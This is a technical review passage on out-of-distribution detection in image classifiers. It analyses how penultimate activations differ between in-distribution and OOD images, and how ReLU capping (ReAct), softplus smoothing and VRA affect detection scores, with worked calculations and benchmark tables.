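The peaks on OOD data might suggest that OOD images produce higher activations overall. On the same kind of network, Guan and colleagues found the opposite. They averaged the 2,048 penultimate activations of each image and found that this mean was usually higher for ImageNet than for any of the four OOD sets. They also used the mean by itself as a detection score:

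| Images | Estimated mean activation | AUROC of the mean alone | AUROC of the energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.421 | – | – |
| iNaturalist | 0.314 | 90.84% | 89.95% |
| SUN | 0.353 | 87.15% | 85.89% |
| Places | 0.370 | 82.12% | 82.86% |
| Textures | 0.367 | 88.22% | 85.99% |

The mean activation alone reached an average AUROC of 87.08%, slightly higher than the energy score's 86.17%. Multiplying the energy score, computed with ReAct, by one plus the mean activation raised the average AUROC from 92.95% to 95.73%.

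The estimated means in the table are less reliable than the AUROC figures. They are the sums that Guan and colleagues report, divided by 2,048. The ImageNet sum is a direct average over training images, to which the network may respond more strongly than to new ID images. For the OOD sets, the researchers fitted a skewed bell curve to the values entering ReLU and calculated the expected output. They gave every unit the same skewness setting, chosen to overestimate the OOD activations. The calculation treats each activation as the ReLU of one value, although a ResNet-50 produces each activation by averaging 49 values after ReLU. Still, the histograms of the mean activation and the AUROC figures do not depend on this calculation, and they support the same conclusion.

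The fitted curve describes the gap but does not explain it. For a cause, Guan and colleagues cite a finding by Vaze and colleagues that the activation vectors of ID images grow longer during training. With ReLU, longer vectors generally have a higher mean. A classifier can separate its classes by lengthening the vectors or by pointing them in different directions. Guan and colleagues suggest that different directions are enough when there are few classes and many units, in which case the gap between ID and OOD should shrink.

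They give this as the reason for their method's weaker result on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, which has many penultimate units. The method averaged 93.81%, behind ViM at 95.24%. On CIFAR-100, with the same architecture, it had the best average of the methods that need no retraining, 89.70%.

A further experiment fits the explanation less well. Guan and colleagues trained for up to 600 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 200, with stronger random alterations of the images, expecting longer ID vectors and better detection. Detection improved by 3.3 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1.4 to 1.6 on CIFAR-100, where length should matter more. The score also includes energy, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of vector length.

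As with the unit means, the contrast is weaker in earlier layers. Adding the mean activations of the first three blocks to the score barely changed the average AUROC on ImageNet, from 95.73% to 95.79%. AUROC rose from 93.47% to 94.04% on Places but fell from 95.87% to 95.05% on Textures. Guan and colleagues note that Textures shares many low-level features with ImageNet.

### Spread within a feature map

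Activations vary more across image positions for ID images than for OOD images. Hassan and colleagues compared ImageNet (ID) with Textures (OOD) on a ResNet-50. For most feature maps, the mean, standard deviation and maximum over positions were all higher on average for the ID images.

These three findings are not independent, because all three values halve if a network responds half as strongly everywhere in a map. A larger gap in the maximum is not automatically a better signal either, since the maximum of a map is never below its mean and is usually far above it. The important question is whether the spread carries information that the mean lacks.

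In plots comparing ImageNet with Textures for EfficientNet-B0, which uses SiLU, the mean separated the two datasets poorly, while the standard deviation and maximum separated them clearly. This limits Hassan and colleagues' claim that all three statistics behave alike across architectures.

One version of the DAVIS method adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each pooled activation before scoring. It was tested with a nearest-neighbour score on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, two recent ImageNet networks that use GELU. Averaged over five OOD sets, AUROC rose from 86.96% to 91.59% on Swin-B and from 86.76% to 90.23% on ConvNeXt-B. Replacing the mean with the maximum lowered AUROC to 85.48% on Swin-B and 83.22% on ConvNeXt-B.

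The largest improvement was for SCALE, a method that multiplies an image's activations by a factor computed from their sums. Adding the standard deviation raised its AUROC on EfficientNet-B0 from 56.31% to 88.06%. But SCALE breaks down when activations are negative, as they can be with SiLU, and adding a standard deviation makes them less negative, so some of the gain may come from fixing this problem. On the ResNet-50, where the activations are never negative, the same addition raised SCALE's AUROC only from 94.71% to 95.03%.

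### Sorted activations and the mean-to-deviation ratio

Guglielmo and Masana use sorted profiles, so a narrow OOD set cannot look more dispersed merely because its images share the same active units, as it can with unit means. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the highest activations were higher for OOD images than for ID images, and the lowest were lower. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the pattern was reversed, so OOD images had more even activations than ID images.

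ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, resembled the CIFAR-10 network. Guglielmo and Masana conclude that the profile depends more on the model than on the dataset. The ImageNet-200 result supports this conclusion, because that network was trained on ImageNet photographs but did not show the ResNet-50's reversed pattern. However, the ResNet-50 also has five times as many classes as the ImageNet-200 network and was trained separately, so its depth may not be the cause of the reversal.

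They also tested an assumption behind SCALE, whose designers modelled activations as Gaussian values passed through ReLU. Under this model, the designers proved that if the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID data than for OOD data, scaling helps detection and setting small activations to zero harms it. In the example with four units, the ratio is 0.58 within an ID image and 1 within an OOD image, so the condition fails.

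It also failed in three of the four standard OpenOOD setups: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 with ResNet-18, and ImageNet with ResNet-50. The sorted profiles suggest that the exception is the ResNet-50 setup, where activations are more unequal on OOD images than on ID images. In the setups where it failed, the largest activations usually made up a greater share of the total on ID images than on OOD images.

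But the ratio does not reliably predict whether scaling works. SCALE lowered the energy score's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.00% to 85.18% but raised it in the other three setups. So it must have helped in at least two setups where the condition fails. Guglielmo and Masana tuned SCALE's percentile setting on OOD data, which may have made it look less harmful.

### Skewness in the training data

Gao and colleagues use skewness without comparing ID and OOD data. Their method limits each unit's activation to a typical range, μ_k ± λ_kσ_k, where λ_k sets the width. Earlier methods of this kind assumed that a unit's activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Gao and colleagues found that many units' activations do not, so they subtract a skewness term, S_k, from both ends of the range.

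The first unit in the example has class averages of 6, 0 and 0, so μ_k is 2, σ_k is 2.83 and S_k is 0.71. With λ_k = 1, the correction shifts the range from [−0.83, 4.83] to [−1.54, 4.12]. When a unit has a right skew, the correction lowers the upper limit, so the method cuts off more of the high activations.

On MobileNet-V2, a small ImageNet classifier, adding the skewness correction to the rest of the method lowered average FPR95 from 32.35% to 27.60% and raised AUROC from 92.88% to 93.97%. The correction may help simply because it lowers the upper limits, which could be tested by shifting every range down by the same amount. The size of the shift is also somewhat arbitrary. If every activation were ten times larger, σ_k would grow tenfold but S_k would stay the same, so the correction would hardly matter.

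### Which patterns hold for which networks

Most findings for an ImageNet ResNet-50 are consistent with an OOD image activating most units less strongly than an ID image does, and a few units more strongly. The weaker activations lower the image's mean activation, even though the few stronger ones raise the top of its sorted profile. If many images in an OOD set strongly activate the same few units, those units also appear as peaks when each unit's activation is averaged across the set.

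In the ResNet-18 networks, however, OOD images have weaker high activations, so capping should achieve little. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, ReAct changed AUROC by −0.7 points on CIFAR-10, +0.4 on CIFAR-100 and +0.6 on ImageNet-200, compared with +3.1 on the ResNet-50. Sun and colleagues gained 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 with their own ResNet-18, which they trained and tested differently. They also describe the right skew of OOD unit means as consistent across architectures, which the four-unit example shows can be true even where OOD activations are more even within each image.

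There is less evidence from networks without ReLU before the final layer, and it is less consistent. For ConvNeXt-Base and a vision transformer, Guglielmo and Masana report strong shifts at both the low and the high ranks, in opposite directions. The mean activation works well as a score on a ResNet-50 but separates ImageNet from Textures poorly on EfficientNet-B0. The claim that OOD activations are more dispersed and more skewed to the right is best supported for unit means in ImageNet networks with ReLU, and even there the narrow range of the OOD test sets may explain part of the difference.

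## How smoothing changes the distribution of a unit's activations

Softplus raises a unit's mean activation because its output is higher than ReLU's at every pre-activation, whereas GELU lowers the mean. The variance and skewness can rise or fall. In a deep network, changes in one layer's activations also affect the next layer, where negative weights turn increases into decreases.

### How much softplus adds

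Softplus raises the low end of a unit's activation distribution and leaves the right tail almost unchanged. It adds (1/β) log(1 + e^(−β|z|)) to ReLU's output, where z is the pre-activation. With β = 1, this amount falls from 0.693 at z = 0 to 0.127 at z = ±2 and 0.007 at z = ±5. A unit with a pre-activation of 5 thus gains about 0.1%, while a unit at −1 goes from 0 to 0.313.

A larger β makes the lift smaller and narrower. With β = 5, the lift is 0.139 at zero and only 0.001 at ±1. The area under the lift curve is π²/(6β²), or about 1.64/β². When β is large, a unit's average lift is therefore close to 1.64/β² times the density of its pre-activations at zero, whatever their distribution, so units whose pre-activations are often near zero gain the most.

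The value of β matters only relative to the spread of the pre-activations. Softplus with sharpness β equals softplus with sharpness 1 applied to βz, divided by β. So multiplying every pre-activation by 5 has the same effect as multiplying β by 5, apart from the scale of the output. If the spread differs between a network's units, a single β smooths some of them much more than others.

### Standard normal pre-activations

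Suppose a unit's pre-activations over many images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the mean, variance and skewness of its activations. These values were calculated for an idealized unit, mostly by numerical integration, not measured from a trained network.

| Activation function | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.341 | 1.64 | 50% |
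| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.405 | 0.337 | 1.65 | none |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.424 | 0.327 | 1.65 | none |
| Softplus, β = 2 | 0.534 | 0.297 | 1.51 | none |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.806 | 0.272 | 1.15 | none |
| Gaussian expected ReLU, σ = 1 | 0.564 | 0.291 | 1.45 | none |
| GELU | 0.282 | 0.346 | 1.77 | none |
| SiLU | 0.207 | 0.313 | 1.67 | none |

For standard normal inputs, the exact mean and variance of ReLU's output are 1/√(2π) and 1/2 − 1/(2π). *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer* (2024) estimates the variance by sampling, and its last estimates are 0.342 for ReLU and 0.347 for GELU.

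With β = 1, softplus doubles the mean of the unit's activations relative to ReLU and lowers their variance by a fifth. The variance falls because softplus brings the activations for positive pre-activations closer together. For example, pre-activations of 0 and 1 give ReLU activations that are 1 apart, but softplus activations of 0.693 and 1.313, which are 0.620 apart. Softplus also gives different outputs for different negative pre-activations, all of which ReLU maps to zero, but here this adds less variance than the compression removes.

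As smoothing increases, skewness first rises slightly, from 1.64 to 1.65, and falls clearly only when β is about 2 or less. A little smoothing reduces the spread near the bottom of the distribution but leaves the right tail in place, so the tail is longer relative to the standard deviation. With heavy smoothing, softplus is close to a straight line with slope 1/2 over the range of the pre-activations, so the variance of the activations approaches 0.25 and their skewness approaches 0. Whether softplus reduces right skew therefore depends on β.

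### The loss of exact zeros

Softplus is positive everywhere, so the exact zeros disappear at any β. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) draws the same contrast between ReLU and softplus. The 50% share of zeros in the table follows from the symmetry of the assumed distribution. Real networks can come close to that share. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) reports that up to half of the hidden units in a trained deep ReLU network output exactly zero.

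Losing the zeros changes pooled activations. In the earlier pooling example, a map with an activation of 5 at four positions and 0 at the other 45 had the same mean, 0.41, as a flat map. If the 45 zeros came from pre-activations of −1, softplus with β = 1 raises the first map's mean to 0.70 and the flat map's to 0.92. If they came from pre-activations of −3, the first map's mean is only 0.45. A pooled softplus activation therefore retains some information about how far below zero the inactive positions were, which ReLU discards.

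### Units that are mostly off or mostly on

The fall in variance depends on where the pre-activations are centred. The next table keeps their standard deviation at 1 and moves their mean.

| Mean pre-activation | Variance with ReLU | Variance with softplus (β = 1) | Average lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0002 | 0.0070 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0.341 | 0.272 | 0.407 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.868 | 0.075 |

For the unit centred at −3, the variance is about 34 times larger with softplus than with ReLU. ReLU outputs zero for almost every input to this unit, while softplus turns differences between negative pre-activations into small differences between activations. The variance with softplus is still tiny in absolute terms, but it could matter to a detector that scales each direction by its variation on the training data, as the Mahalanobis score does.

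*Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020) recorded how often each ReLU in several ResNets outputs zero. In networks where training adjusted only the BatchNorm constants, many ReLUs were always off or always on. Networks are rarely trained this way, so ordinary classifiers may have fewer such units.

### An exact rule for Gaussian smoothing

The mean of Gaussian expected ReLU has a simple formula. Let the pre-activation z be normal with mean μ and variance s², and let the noise ε have variance σ². The smoothed activation is the average of ReLU(z − ε) over ε. Averaging it over images as well gives the mean of ReLU(z − ε) over both z and ε. Because z − ε is normal with mean μ and variance s² + σ², the smoothed unit has the same mean as a ReLU unit whose pre-activation has the extra variance σ²:

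mean = μΦ(μ/τ) + τφ(μ/τ), with τ = √(s² + σ²)

When μ = 0, the mean activation is 0.399τ. Adding noise of variance 1 to standard normal pre-activations raises the mean by a factor of √2, from 0.399 to 0.564.

The rule applies only to the mean. ReLU applied to the noisier pre-activation would have a variance of 0.682, twice its variance of 0.341 without the noise. Of the 0.682, 0.391 comes from the noise at a fixed z, which the smoothed function averages out. The smoothed function's variance is therefore 0.291, lower than ReLU's 0.341.

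The rule also gives a good approximation for softplus. Dombrowski et al. (2019) match the logistic noise to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of log(2)√(2π)/β, or about 1.74/β. The rule then gives a mean of 0.800 for β = 1, where the exact value is 0.806, and 0.422 for β = 5, where the exact value is 0.424.

### GELU and SiLU change the distribution differently

On standard normal pre-activations, GELU has a lower mean than ReLU (0.282 instead of 0.399), a slightly higher variance and a higher skewness (1.77). Softplus with β = 1 has a higher mean than ReLU and a lower variance and skewness. SiLU lowers the mean even more than GELU, but its variance is lower than ReLU's and its skewness is slightly higher. We therefore cannot predict how a function changes any of these three quantities just from knowing that it is smoother than ReLU.

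The means fall because GELU and SiLU lie below ReLU everywhere except at zero. SiLU lies further below, so its mean falls further.

Like softplus, GELU approaches ReLU when the pre-activations are large. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* uses this fact to derive ReLU's formulas from GELU's by multiplying the input by α, dividing the output by α and letting α grow. A GELU unit therefore behaves much like a ReLU unit when its pre-activations have a standard deviation of 10, but not when the standard deviation is 0.1.

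### What the next layer receives

A unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activations below it. If each activation aᵢ rises by a lift δᵢ, the unit's pre-activation changes by

Σ wᵢδᵢ

Replacing ReLU with softplus raises every activation in the first layer. Positive weights pass these increases on to the next layer, but negative weights turn them into decreases, so some activations in later layers fall.

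The size of these changes depends on the weights. Suppose a layer has n units with independent standard normal pre-activations, and the next layer's weights are random with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common initialization for ReLU networks. Each pre-activation in the next layer is then the sum of an offset that is the same for every image and a part that varies between images. The offset equals the sum of the unit's incoming weights multiplied by the mean activation of the first layer.

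| First-layer function | Standard deviation of the offset, over units | Standard deviation within a unit, over images |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.14 | 0.74 |

The offsets double in size, while the part that carries information about the image shrinks. This happens even though the weights average zero over many random draws, because in any one draw a unit's weights typically sum to about 1.4 in magnitude, regardless of the number of units. If the weights also have a nonzero mean, the lifts add up in proportion to the number of units. With 1,000 units and an average weight of 0.005, the pre-activation rises by about 2.

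Similar offsets appear in untrained ReLU networks. Brock, De and Smith, in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (2021), passed random normal inputs through a residual network without normalization. The average squared mean of a channel (one feature map) grew rapidly with depth until it exceeded the average variance within a channel. When they removed the ReLUs, the squared means stayed close to zero. They also attribute the effect to the nonzero average of any particular set of random weights. Softplus has a higher mean than ReLU and should strengthen the effect, though their experiment did not test this.

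BatchNorm would remove the offsets if it used fresh statistics, but after ReLU is replaced post hoc, it still uses the mean and standard deviation stored during training with ReLU. In the random-weight example, the change in a unit's offset is typically about 0.70 of the stored standard deviation with β = 1 and about 0.04 with β = 5. BatchNorm also divides by 0.83 although the actual standard deviation is now 0.74, so the normalized values vary about 11% less than in training. The next activation function then receives pre-activations with the wrong mean and spread, and adds its own lifts.

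### When the accumulated error is small

The researchers behind *Explaining Explanations* (2020) describe the effect of such a replacement on a trained network's outputs as minimal, and conclude that no retraining is necessary. A simple bound shows when this is reasonable. Let K be the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit, and let e be the largest error in the activations of one layer. The next layer's pre-activations are then wrong by at most Ke. Softplus never has a slope above 1, so it does not enlarge this error, and its own lift adds at most log(2)/β. After L layers, the error is therefore at most

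(log(2)/β)(1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1))

For any fixed network, a large enough β makes the error as small as desired. But with K = 2 and ten layers, the bound is 709/β, which guarantees very little at β = 1. Actual errors are usually far smaller than this bound because positive and negative weights partly cancel.

### Why training can cancel the shift

A network that trains with softplus from the start can compensate for the lifts. If a unit's weights sum to 1.4 and each activation below it has an average lift of 0.407, lowering the unit's bias by 0.57 cancels the change in its offset. If the network uses BatchNorm, the stored statistics come from softplus activations, so there is no mismatch. The weights can also adjust to the part of the lift that varies from image to image, which a constant can't cancel.

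Training could even undo the smoothing, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 has the same effect as making β ten times larger. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) argue that a smaller β makes explanation maps more robust, but only when comparing networks whose weights have the same overall size.

The higher mean may still affect how well a network trains. In *Rethinking Activation Functions*, Peng, Zheng and Liu (2026) studied the mean activation, which they call activation bias. They trained small residual networks to imitate a fixed network of the same design, with and without subtracting a constant from every activation. For pre-activations with variance 1/3, they calculated constants of 0.230 for ReLU, 0.115 for GELU and 0.077 for SiLU. The same calculation gives 0.733 for softplus with β = 1, which they did not test. Subtracting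 the constant slowed learning at first but led to a lower final loss.

Peng and colleagues also show how small mean activations add up across a layer. If n units share a mean activation μ, the mean contributes nμ² to the curvature of a squared loss in one direction of the next layer's weights. On standard normal pre-activations, this term is about four times as large with softplus (β = 1) as with ReLU, and high curvature requires smaller training steps.

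Their experiments also show the limits of calculations that assume normal pre-activations. In the small networks, the calculated constants kept the mean activations near zero throughout training. In larger models, the means differed between layers and changed rapidly, so the researchers had to subtract each layer's current mean instead. The figures for a standard normal unit therefore indicate the direction of the change, but may be far from the values in a particular layer of a real classifier.

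### Correcting a trained network

When softplus replaces ReLU after training, the weights and biases keep the values learned with ReLU. Softplus raises each unit's mean activation, which one could correct by subtracting a constant. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, lists a version of softplus that subtracts log 2 to bring the mean closer to zero. But no single constant suits every unit. Subtracting 0.407 restores ReLU's mean when the pre-activations are standard normal. If they have the same variance but a mean of 3 or −3, softplus raises the mean activation by only 0.075, so subtracting 0.407 leaves it 0.33 too low.

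Recomputing the BatchNorm statistics on ID images, with softplus in place, would correct each unit separately. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) describes a method that converts a trained network to a different architecture by replacing its parts. It reports that recomputing these statistics after the replacement changed performance significantly, but the converted network was then trained further, so the result does not show how well the correction works alone. The correction also cannot remove the lifts at the last ReLU of a ResNet-50, because only pooling and the final linear layer follow it, so those lifts go directly into the penultimate activations and the logits.

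A third option is to combine two functions with opposite effects. Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, replaced every ReLU in trained ResNets with the average of softplus and Swish, which is SiLU with adjustable sharpness. They point out that softplus raises a unit's mean and Swish lowers it, and that very deep models can't recover from either shift without further training. One of their settings combines softplus at a sharpness of 5 with Swish at a sharpness of 4. On standard normal pre-activations, the two functions have means of 0.424 and 0.365, which average 0.394, close to ReLU's 0.399.

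Hu and Balestriero measured accuracy rather than the distribution of activations, so their experiments give indirect evidence about the shift. They modified the activation functions of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then trained a new linear classifier on its features for each of 13 other datasets. Accuracy rose by a relative average of 2.96% with softplus alone, 0.23% with Swish alone and 3.46% with the two combined. All three figures are inflated because they chose the sharpness on the test data. The test is also lenient, because the new classifiers could absorb any constant shift in the features. Ji and colleagues report detection results for their softplus networks but no hidden-activation statistics.

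With the original ImageNet classifier, the combination raised the accuracy of the ResNet-18 only from 69.76% to 69.84%, and no setting improved on ReLU for the 50-layer or 152-layer network. Deeper networks also did best with less smoothing in transfers to nine datasets, where the average chosen setting corresponds to a softplus β of about 5 for the 18-layer network, 14 for the 50-layer network and 20 for the 152-layer network. Errors that accumulate through the layers would produce this pattern, but the three networks also differ in width and block design. The search included no softplus β below 2.

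## The argument that smoothing separates the two kinds of input

Ji and colleagues write that softplus is especially effective when OOD activations are more chaotic and more positively skewed than ID activations. They promise to analyze the mechanism, but they give no argument for this condition and report no measurements of activations. The condition closely matches one that Sun and colleagues derived for ReAct in 2021. But ReAct caps high activations, while softplus mainly raises low ones, so the older derivation may not apply.

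A full argument that smoothing improves the energy score, or any other score that rises with the logits, needs four premises:

1. OOD activations are more dispersed and more skewed to the right than ID activations.
2. As a result, the operation raises ID activations more than OOD activations, or lowers them less.
3. The final layer carries this difference into the logits.
4. The spread of the scores does not grow enough to cancel the gain.

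The evidence for greater dispersion and skewness comes mainly from unit means in an ImageNet ResNet-50. ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 show the reverse pattern within single images, so the argument cannot explain an improvement on networks like these. Even on the ResNet-50, the other three premises need separate support.

### Why capping high activations helps

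ReAct replaces each penultimate activation z with min(z, c). With c = 1, an activation of 0.4 stays the same and an activation of 3 becomes 1. The reduction is z − c for activations above the cap and zero for the rest, so the average reduction depends only on how many activations exceed the cap and by how much, and it is larger for a group whose activations have a longer right tail.

To calculate the reduction, Sun and colleagues model an ID activation as a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values set to zero. The average reduction is then

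R = σφ((c − μ)/σ) − (c − μ)[1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)]

For OOD activations they assume that each unit has its own typical value and that these values are skewed to the right across units. Pooling the units gives a skewed distribution, which they model with two half bell curves that meet at μ. The left half has width (1 + ε)σ and the right half has width (1 − ε)σ, so a negative ε means a longer right tail. Writing k for 1 − ε, the average reduction becomes

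R = k²σφ((c − μ)/(kσ)) − k(c − μ)[1 − Φ((c − μ)/(kσ))]

This formula equals the ID formula when ε = 0. The reduction grows with both σ and k. The table applies the formulas with μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the values Sun and colleagues use in their plot.

| σ | ε | Mean activation | Average reduction | Mean after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.542 | 0.042 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.698 | 0.198 | 0.500 |
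| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.823 | 0.137 | 0.686 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 1.179 | 0.481 | 0.698 |

If the top row stands for ID activations and the bottom row for OOD activations, the cap lowers the OOD mean by 0.48 and the ID mean by only 0.04.

The model does not describe the real network well. It gives OOD images a higher mean activation than ID images, but Guan and colleagues measured the opposite on the same kind of ResNet-50. The conclusion can still hold, since OOD images may have a lower mean but more activations far above the cap. The sorted activation profiles for the ResNet-50 fit this pattern.

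The cap works well on this network in experiments. Sun and colleagues set the cap, c, so that a chosen share of ID activations falls below it, then computed the energy score. The detection figures below are averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| ID activations below the cap | c | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no cap) | – | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99% | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
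| 95% | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65% | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |

The 90% setting was chosen using images of random noise, not the test sets. Capping only the top 1% of activations achieves half the improvement in FPR95, which supports the right-tail explanation. A cap of 0.50 makes detection worse overall, presumably because it also removes differences between ordinary activations that the detector needs. Capping the output of the third of the network's four blocks instead of the last raised FPR95 to 63.87%.

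Capping does not help every network. In *VRA*, Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023) tested it on ten ImageNet classifiers. Capping lowered FPR95 by 22 to 27 points on five ResNets. But it raised FPR95 from 54.33% to 67.81% on VGG-16, an older convolutional network without BatchNorm, and from 50.49% to 59.02% on a version of VGG-16 with BatchNorm. They conclude that BatchNorm may not be the only cause of overconfidence on OOD images and that the architecture also matters.

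### Softplus changes the other end of the distribution

Softplus barely changes the high activations that ReAct would cap. But Ji and colleagues say softplus reduces the influence of hidden units on OOD outputs, much as Sun and colleagues say capping does.

A group of images with more activations above the cap need not have more pre-activations near zero, where softplus differs most from ReLU. A simple example illustrates the case where OOD pre-activations are more dispersed. Its numbers are this report's own calculation, not a published result, and use Gaussian smoothing with σ = 1.737, which is close to softplus with β = 1.

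Suppose that pre-activations are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ID images and 2 on OOD images. ReLU then gives mean activations of 0.399 for ID images and 0.798 for OOD. By the rule for Gaussian smoothing, the ID mean becomes 0.399 × √(1 + 1.737²) = 0.800, and the OOD mean becomes 0.399 × √(4 + 1.737²) = 1.057. The ID mean rises by 0.401 and the OOD mean by only 0.259, so the gap between them falls from 0.399 to 0.257.

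Smoothing raises the mean activation less on OOD images, as the argument requires, because their pre-activations already vary more widely and added noise has less effect. If a high mean activation raises the score, smoothing therefore reduces an advantage that OOD images should not have.

If the two groups are exchanged, so that ID images have the standard deviation of 2, the ID mean exceeds the OOD mean by 0.399 with ReLU and by 0.257 with smoothing, so the same smoothing shrinks a gap that was helping the detector.

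The groups' pre-activations may also be centred at different values. The table adds two such cases, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

| ID pre-activations | OOD pre-activations | ID mean minus OOD mean, ReLU | ID mean minus OOD mean, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, s.d. 1 | Mean 0, s.d. 2 | −0.399 | −0.257 |
| Mean 0, s.d. 2 | Mean 0, s.d. 1 | 0.399 | 0.257 |
| Mean 0, s.d. 1 | Mean −1, s.d. 1 | 0.316 | 0.403 |
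| Mean 1, s.d. 1 | Mean 0, s.d. 1 | 0.684 | 0.597 |

When a unit's pre-activation is near zero for ID images and further below zero for OOD images, smoothing widens the gap between its outputs, because it raises values near zero more than those further below. When the pre-activation is above zero for ID images and near zero for OOD images, smoothing narrows the gap. A real network has units of all these kinds, and the same image may affect them differently.

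We can't tell which cases dominate in Ji and colleagues' networks. On a ResNet-50, ID images have the higher mean activation overall, so the case in the first row that favours smoothing cannot be typical of the whole layer. It may still describe the few units with peaks on OOD images.

Ji and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that softplus works the same way as a cap. On BiT, ReAct raised the energy score's average AUROC by 5.2 points and softplus raised it by 1.0, whereas on VGG, ReAct raised it by 0.6 points and softplus by 5.1. If both methods corrected the same high activations, we would expect them to help the same network most, though two networks are too few to settle the question.

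A smooth function may also weaken the difference in mean activation. Hassan and colleagues found that in a ResNet-18 with SiLU in place of ReLU, mean activation separated the two kinds of input poorly, as it did in EfficientNet-B0. They attribute the weak results of standard detectors on such networks to the loss of zero activations, which softplus also causes.

### What a true neighbourhood average might do

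Ji and colleagues describe softplus as averaging over nearby images, but such averaging might affect high activations more than softplus does. *AdaSCALE* (2025) reports that slightly changing the pixels with the least influence on a ResNet-50's prediction shifted the highest activations much more on OOD images than on ID images, and that the units with high activations were less stable.

If an OOD image produces a peak that its near neighbours do not share, averaging over the neighbours will lower that peak. ID peaks are more stable, so averaging would lower them less. Neighbourhood averaging would therefore have an effect similar to that of a cap, for a reason unrelated to units near zero.

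Softplus in a single unit cannot reproduce this effect, because a pre-activation of 5 still gives an activation of about 5, no matter how much the pre-activation would vary if the image changed.

### Which activations to raise and which to lower

Xu and colleagues ask which function g of a penultimate activation z would best separate the two groups. They look for a function that makes the ID mean of g(z) as high as possible relative to the OOD mean, without changing ID activations too much. Formally, they minimize

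E_in[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ(E_in[g(z)] − E_out[g(z)])

where E_in and E_out are averages over ID and OOD activations, and λ sets how much change to allow. Let p_in(z) and p_out(z) be the densities of the two groups. At each z, the choice of g(z) affects only

(g(z) − z)² p_in(z) − 2λg(z)(p_in(z) − p_out(z))

Setting the derivative with respect to g(z) to zero gives the solution:

g(z) = z + λ(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z))

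The best function raises activations that are more common on ID images and lowers those that are more common on OOD images. With λ = 0.5, an activation three times as common on OOD images falls by 1, while one three times as common on ID images rises by 0.33. The activations that should rise therefore depend on the two distributions, and swapping the two distributions would change which ones should rise, as in the example with two standard deviations.

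Xu and colleagues estimated the densities from histograms, with ImageNet as ID and iNaturalist, SUN and Places as OOD. In all three cases, the formula lowered both low and high activations and raised those in between. They approximated this with a simpler function, variational rectified activation (VRA), which sets activations below one threshold to zero, caps those above another and leaves the rest unchanged. VRA+ also adds a constant to the middle range. For the lower threshold, they tried values between the 50th and 70th percentiles of ID activations, so the method sets at least half of these activations to zero.

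| Method (ResNet-50) | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.72% | 59.26% | 64.92% | 53.72% | 58.40% |
| ReAct | 20.38% | 24.20% | 33.85% | 47.30% | 31.43% |
| VRA | 15.70% | 26.94% | 37.85% | 21.47% | 25.49% |
| VRA+ | 15.48% | 23.50% | 34.62% | 19.66% | 23.31% |

Most of VRA's advantage over ReAct comes from Textures, and VRA does slightly worse than ReAct on SUN and Places. For a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, capping alone lowered the average FPR95 only from 26.55% to 26.45%, while VRA lowered it to 17.74%. Changing the low activations therefore helps on some networks where capping does little.

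This counts against the argument about softplus, because softplus raises the low activations that VRA removes. The comparison is not exact, since VRA changes activations after pooling and softplus changes the value at each position before pooling. Still, if low activations are more common on OOD images, as in these histograms, raising them should bring the OOD mean closer to the ID mean.

Xu and colleagues also tested the formula with densities estimated from all the ID and OOD data, including the images they then tried to detect. FPR95 on ImageNet fell to 3.50%, compared with 13.09% when the densities came from a random 1% of the data, so much of the near-perfect result may come from fitting those test images. A deployed detector would not have the OOD images used in either estimate. The formula also uses only the mean activation, and a higher mean activation on ID images does not guarantee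 higher logits.

### From activations to logits

To extend their argument to the logits, Sun and colleagues assume that the cap lowers every unit's mean activation by δ more on OOD images than on in-distribution images. They also assume that each class's weights add up to a positive number. Each logit then falls further on OOD images, by δ times the sum of its class's weights.

They argue that the assumption about the weights doesn't make the argument less general, because adding a constant k to every weight can make all the sums positive without changing the predicted probabilities. This raises every logit by k times the sum of the image's activations, which cancels in the softmax function.

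The energy score, however, rises by the same amount as the logits, and that amount differs between images. Guan and colleagues estimate that the 2,048 activations of the ResNet-50 add up to about 862 for an average ImageNet image and 643 for an average iNaturalist image. With k = 0.01, the energy score would rise by 8.6 and 6.4 respectively. The change adds a multiple of the mean activation to the score, and the mean activation is a good detector by itself.

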